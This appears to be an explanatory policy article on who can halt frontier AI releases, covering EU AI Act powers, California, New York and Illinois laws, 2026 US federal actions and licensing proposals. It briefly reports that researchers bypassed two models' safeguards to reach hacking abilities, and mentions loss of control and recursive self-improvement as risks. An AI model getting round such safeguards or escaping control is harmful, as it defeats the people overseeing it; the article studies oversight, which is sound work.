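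A national authority can let a provider skip the wait for exceptional reasons, such as public security or protecting life and health. The permission is temporary, and the authority must first conclude that the system meets the requirements. If neither the Commission nor another member state objects within 15 days, the permission stands. In an emergency, police and civil protection authorities can use a system before requesting permission. If the authority then refuses, they must stop using it immediately and discard the results.

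None of these assessments is compulsory yet. In July 2026, the European Union postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which had been due to apply from August 2 that year, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new dates are December 2, 2027, for the listed uses and August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. A provider that lawfully starts selling a system before the relevant date can generally keep selling the same design without a certificate until it significantly changes that design, so a company whose system might fail the assessment has a reason to launch early.

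The amendments also put the Commission in charge of some assessments. When a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model and the system needs outside assessment, the company must apply to the Commission's AI Office. The Commission then entrusts a notified body to do the assessment on its behalf. This resembles the FAA's delegation to Boeing, but the assessors don't work for the company they assess, and the Commission can withdraw the delegation "with immediate effect". The company still pays the notified body directly. Few systems will be affected, because the AI Office doesn't oversee such systems when they are part of regulated products, and most other listed uses don't need an outside assessor.

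### Europe's power to withdraw a model

Notified bodies don't certify general-purpose models. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks if its model may pose systemic risks, which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must also test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. It doesn't need the Commission's consent to release the model, so if the Commission does nothing, the release goes ahead.

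Article 93 lets the Commission request that a developer "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". A developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission may discuss the problem with the developer and make any promised safeguards legally binding. It can also run its own evaluation of a model, using the developer's software interface or the source code.

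These enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. They amount to a right to halt a model's use, which would come too late if users had already downloaded its weights.

Authorities can also act against AI systems, the products that companies build on models. Once the high-risk rules apply, national authorities will be able to order a provider to remove a serious risk even if the system meets every requirement in the Act. This is close to an unrestricted power to block, but it applies only after launch. For systems under its own supervision, the AI Office can order a company to comply and fine it up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day it doesn't. A company with €36.5 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €5 million a day. The Office must first send the company its preliminary findings, which reduces the risk of a hasty mistake but leaves a dangerous system in use for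 longer.

### Three state laws without a veto

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most advanced AI models. All three laws mainly require developers to disclose what they are doing.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Notable duty | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Report them within 72 hours | Have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028 |
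| Official approval before release | Not required | Not required | Not required |

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. If a developer commits in its framework not to release a certain kind of model without particular safeguards, breaking that commitment is illegal, and the state can penalise the developer. The developer has in effect created its own hold point, but it can change the framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

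The limits of this approach appeared within weeks. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had left out safeguards that its framework required for such a model. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI said the safeguards were needed only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests suggested the model could not. OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure that ability.

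The dispute shows that a developer that writes an unclear rule can release a model under its own reading of the rule and argue about it afterwards, though it doesn't prove a violation. Customers were already using the model, and the attorney general's office wouldn't say whether it was investigating.

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so even the smallest of them would take in enough revenue to cover the maximum fine in less than 18 hours. Several violations could cost more, and a company may care more about its reputation than the fine. But a developer that stood to gain hundreds of millions of dollars from a release would have little financial reason to hold it back.

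The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, barred developers from deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53, and the rewritten law leaves out the ban. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that fines for a first violation reach $1 million.

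Even the original ban would not have created an independent validator. The developer would have judged the risk first, and the attorney general would have had to persuade a court that the developer was wrong. But the court could have considered whether the model was too dangerous to release, whereas under the present law it would mainly consider whether the developer told the truth and followed its own plan.

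The Illinois audits could make that plan more reliable. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. An auditor who finds that staff skipped a safety test can embarrass the company and give the state evidence for a penalty. But a developer usually releases a major model about every 110 days, so it would release about three between audits.

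A state can also ask a judge to stop a company under other laws. On September 28, 2026, Florida's attorney general sought an order halting OpenAI's model development, arguing that the company couldn't properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). A judge can issue a binding order but may know little about AI and has to rely on evidence from opposing sides.

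### The federal order that disclaimed a veto

The Trump administration began reviewing advanced models in 2026 without claiming a general right to block their release. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* describes an agreement that lets the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models. According to the article, officials "are not blocking releases", but their reviews could still affect how and when models reach the public.

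On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. He had rejected an earlier draft hours before he was due to sign it, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final version created a voluntary 30-day review window and imposed no new mandatory rules. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency was to run classified tests of models' abilities. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaimed any authority to create "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirements".

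### Two models taken offline

Ten days later, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter on June 12 requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) and Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) confirm the shutdown. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 for general use three days before the letter.

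The letter followed reports that researchers had bypassed the models' safeguards and gained access to powerful hacking abilities. Anthropic called the weaknesses minor and common to other companies' models. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not tell who was right.

The legal basis was new. Commerce relied on its authority over emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and on a rule meant to keep exports from foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown notes that the department had said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it didn't already have it. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued, arguing that the directive exceeded the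 government's powers.

The directive worked faster than almost any safety regulator could, but it was crude. The stated concern was foreign access, but American hospitals and software companies lost the models too. In a June 26 letter, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5.

Anthropic also had few of the protections that a drug company has under a clinical hold. Congress exempted export-control decisions from the usual procedures for challenging a federal agency in court. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* (2026) urged Commerce to publish the nature of the threat and what Anthropic had to do to resolve it. It also reported speculation that the administration had singled the company out, since the Department of War had designated it a supply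 chain risk in February. The designation doesn't establish a political motive, but the suspicion was hard to rebut while the nature of the threat remained secret.

### Requests and promises

By the end of June, a government request was enough to delay a model. Officials asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners before the public. SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026) reports that Sam Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI had no known legal duty to agree, but it had just seen a rival lose two models overnight, and Altman described the arrangement as the fastest path to a broad release. Under these conditions, an official without a formal veto can have much of the real authority over a launch.

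The administration then developed a standing review process. In early August, leading AI companies agreed to a voluntary framework that lets the government examine advanced models, as Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported. The White House had no plans to publish the framework, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Secrecy may be necessary for the hacking tests, but it is harder to justify for the deadlines, the grounds for objecting to a model and the consequences of ignoring an objection, which a smaller developer would need to know.

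On September 29, Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed an accord at the White House. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI took part. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. According to its text, it might later "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

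| Federal action in 2026 | Legal force | Effect on releases |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June 2 | Directs federal agencies; voluntary for companies | None required |
| Export-control letter, June 12 | Binding, though a customer has challenged it in court | Anthropic switched off two models |
| Request about GPT-5.6, June | None known | OpenAI staggered the release |
| Review framework, August | Voluntary and unpublished | Government can review models |
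| White House accord, September 29 | "Morally binding" | None required |

The accord could still help a validator inside a company, because a board committee that receives an auditor's report has less excuse for failing to act on a fault than directors who never heard about it. But the announced terms neither let the auditor block a release nor require the committee to stop one.

### Proposals for a legal veto

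In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both asked Congress for mandatory testing but disagreed about what should happen when a model fails. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) compares their plans. OpenAI proposed that CAISI evaluate each advanced model before release. Under this plan, CAISI could not block the model, and the developer could ship it if the evaluation missed a deadline. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on the FAA, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed.

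Two days later, the government did block Anthropic's models, by a different route. The company still supported a power to block, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

A bill introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025 falls between the two plans. It would bar developers from deploying an advanced system unless they took part in federal testing, with a fine of at least $1 million a day for violations. But developers would not have to pass the tests, so the government could not stop one that took part and did badly.

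The best argument for a legal veto is that AI companies don't bear most of the harm their models could do. A company weighing only its own losses will set L too low in the blocking rule. A licensing law would also hold a cautious company's American rivals to the same standard. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Rugaber and colleagues that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" between developers. The company also couldn't dismiss a government validator, although the government could.

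Licensing need not cover everything people do with AI. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, accepts strong controls on the release of the most capable models but argues that a hospital or bank should decide whether an AI system may take a particular action there, because the institution knows the circumstances and is responsible for the result. This division of work is sensible, since a regulator can test whether a model helps people build weapons but can't review every payment the model makes. Wang also promotes a system for recording and approving such actions, and so has some interest in moving control towards the organisations that would use it.

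### Who would do the testing

The practical objection to licensing is that the government may not have enough qualified people. Khan counts roughly five leading American developers. If each released a major model every 110 days, CAISI would receive about 17 a year. If it could properly review only ten, the other seven would go on sale without a completed review under OpenAI's plan. If models had to wait for approval instead, the queue would grow by seven a year, and some models would be obsolete before anyone examined them.

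More staff would solve much of this problem, and 17 models a year is few by the standards of drug or aircraft regulation. A late review could also trigger a limited release to vetted customers, as with GPT-5.6, instead of full approval or an indefinite wait. But small updates would add to the work, and the government would compete for experts with companies that can pay far more.

Money won't immediately produce good tests, either. Khan points out that researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. A regulator would therefore have to rely on judgement for some of the dangers that licensing is supposed to prevent.

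Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop the missing methods with the companies it evaluates. Excluding these companies would be impractical because they have the models and the expertise, but they would also gain from tests their models can pass. Khan recommends public consultation on changes to binding rules, which would at least let outside scientists see and criticise a lenient test. She also warns that mandatory reviews could become a "tollbooth" for start-ups, which have fewer staff to deal with a regulator than OpenAI does.

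Some proposals give the testing to private bodies. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy oversight from one of them. The government would set the required results and withdraw the licence of any regulator that didn't achieve them. These bodies could hire experts faster and pay them more than a public agency could. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, proposed a weaker version, with voluntary certification that would give a developer some protection in lawsuits. Under that bill, a refusal to certify a model could make its release riskier for the company but couldn't prevent it.

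Private bodies would compete for business from the companies they were supposed to restrain. Suppose three bodies each detect 80% of unsafe models, their mistakes are independent, and a developer can go to the next one after a refusal. An unsafe model would have a 49% chance of approval, compared with 20% if the first refusal were final. The government could prevent this by assigning the assessor itself or by making each refusal binding on the other bodies. Khan thinks that with so few developers, setting up a government-run service could be faster than building a private industry from nothing, and the service could be more independent.

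OpenAI's plan would also replace state laws with federal ones. Khan warns that if Congress cancelled the state rules before CAISI had working tests, there could be a period with neither. The state laws don't let anyone block a model, but they require companies to publish their safety plans and follow them.

An administration could also use a government veto politically, to hold back a company it disliked or approve one whose success it wanted to celebrate. On the day of the accord, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI, which could make it harder for an agency to refuse a model. Congress could reduce the danger of political use by giving the decision to officials with fixed terms and requiring them to publish their reasons and respond promptly once a company has fixed the fault. It could also give companies a right of appeal to a court.
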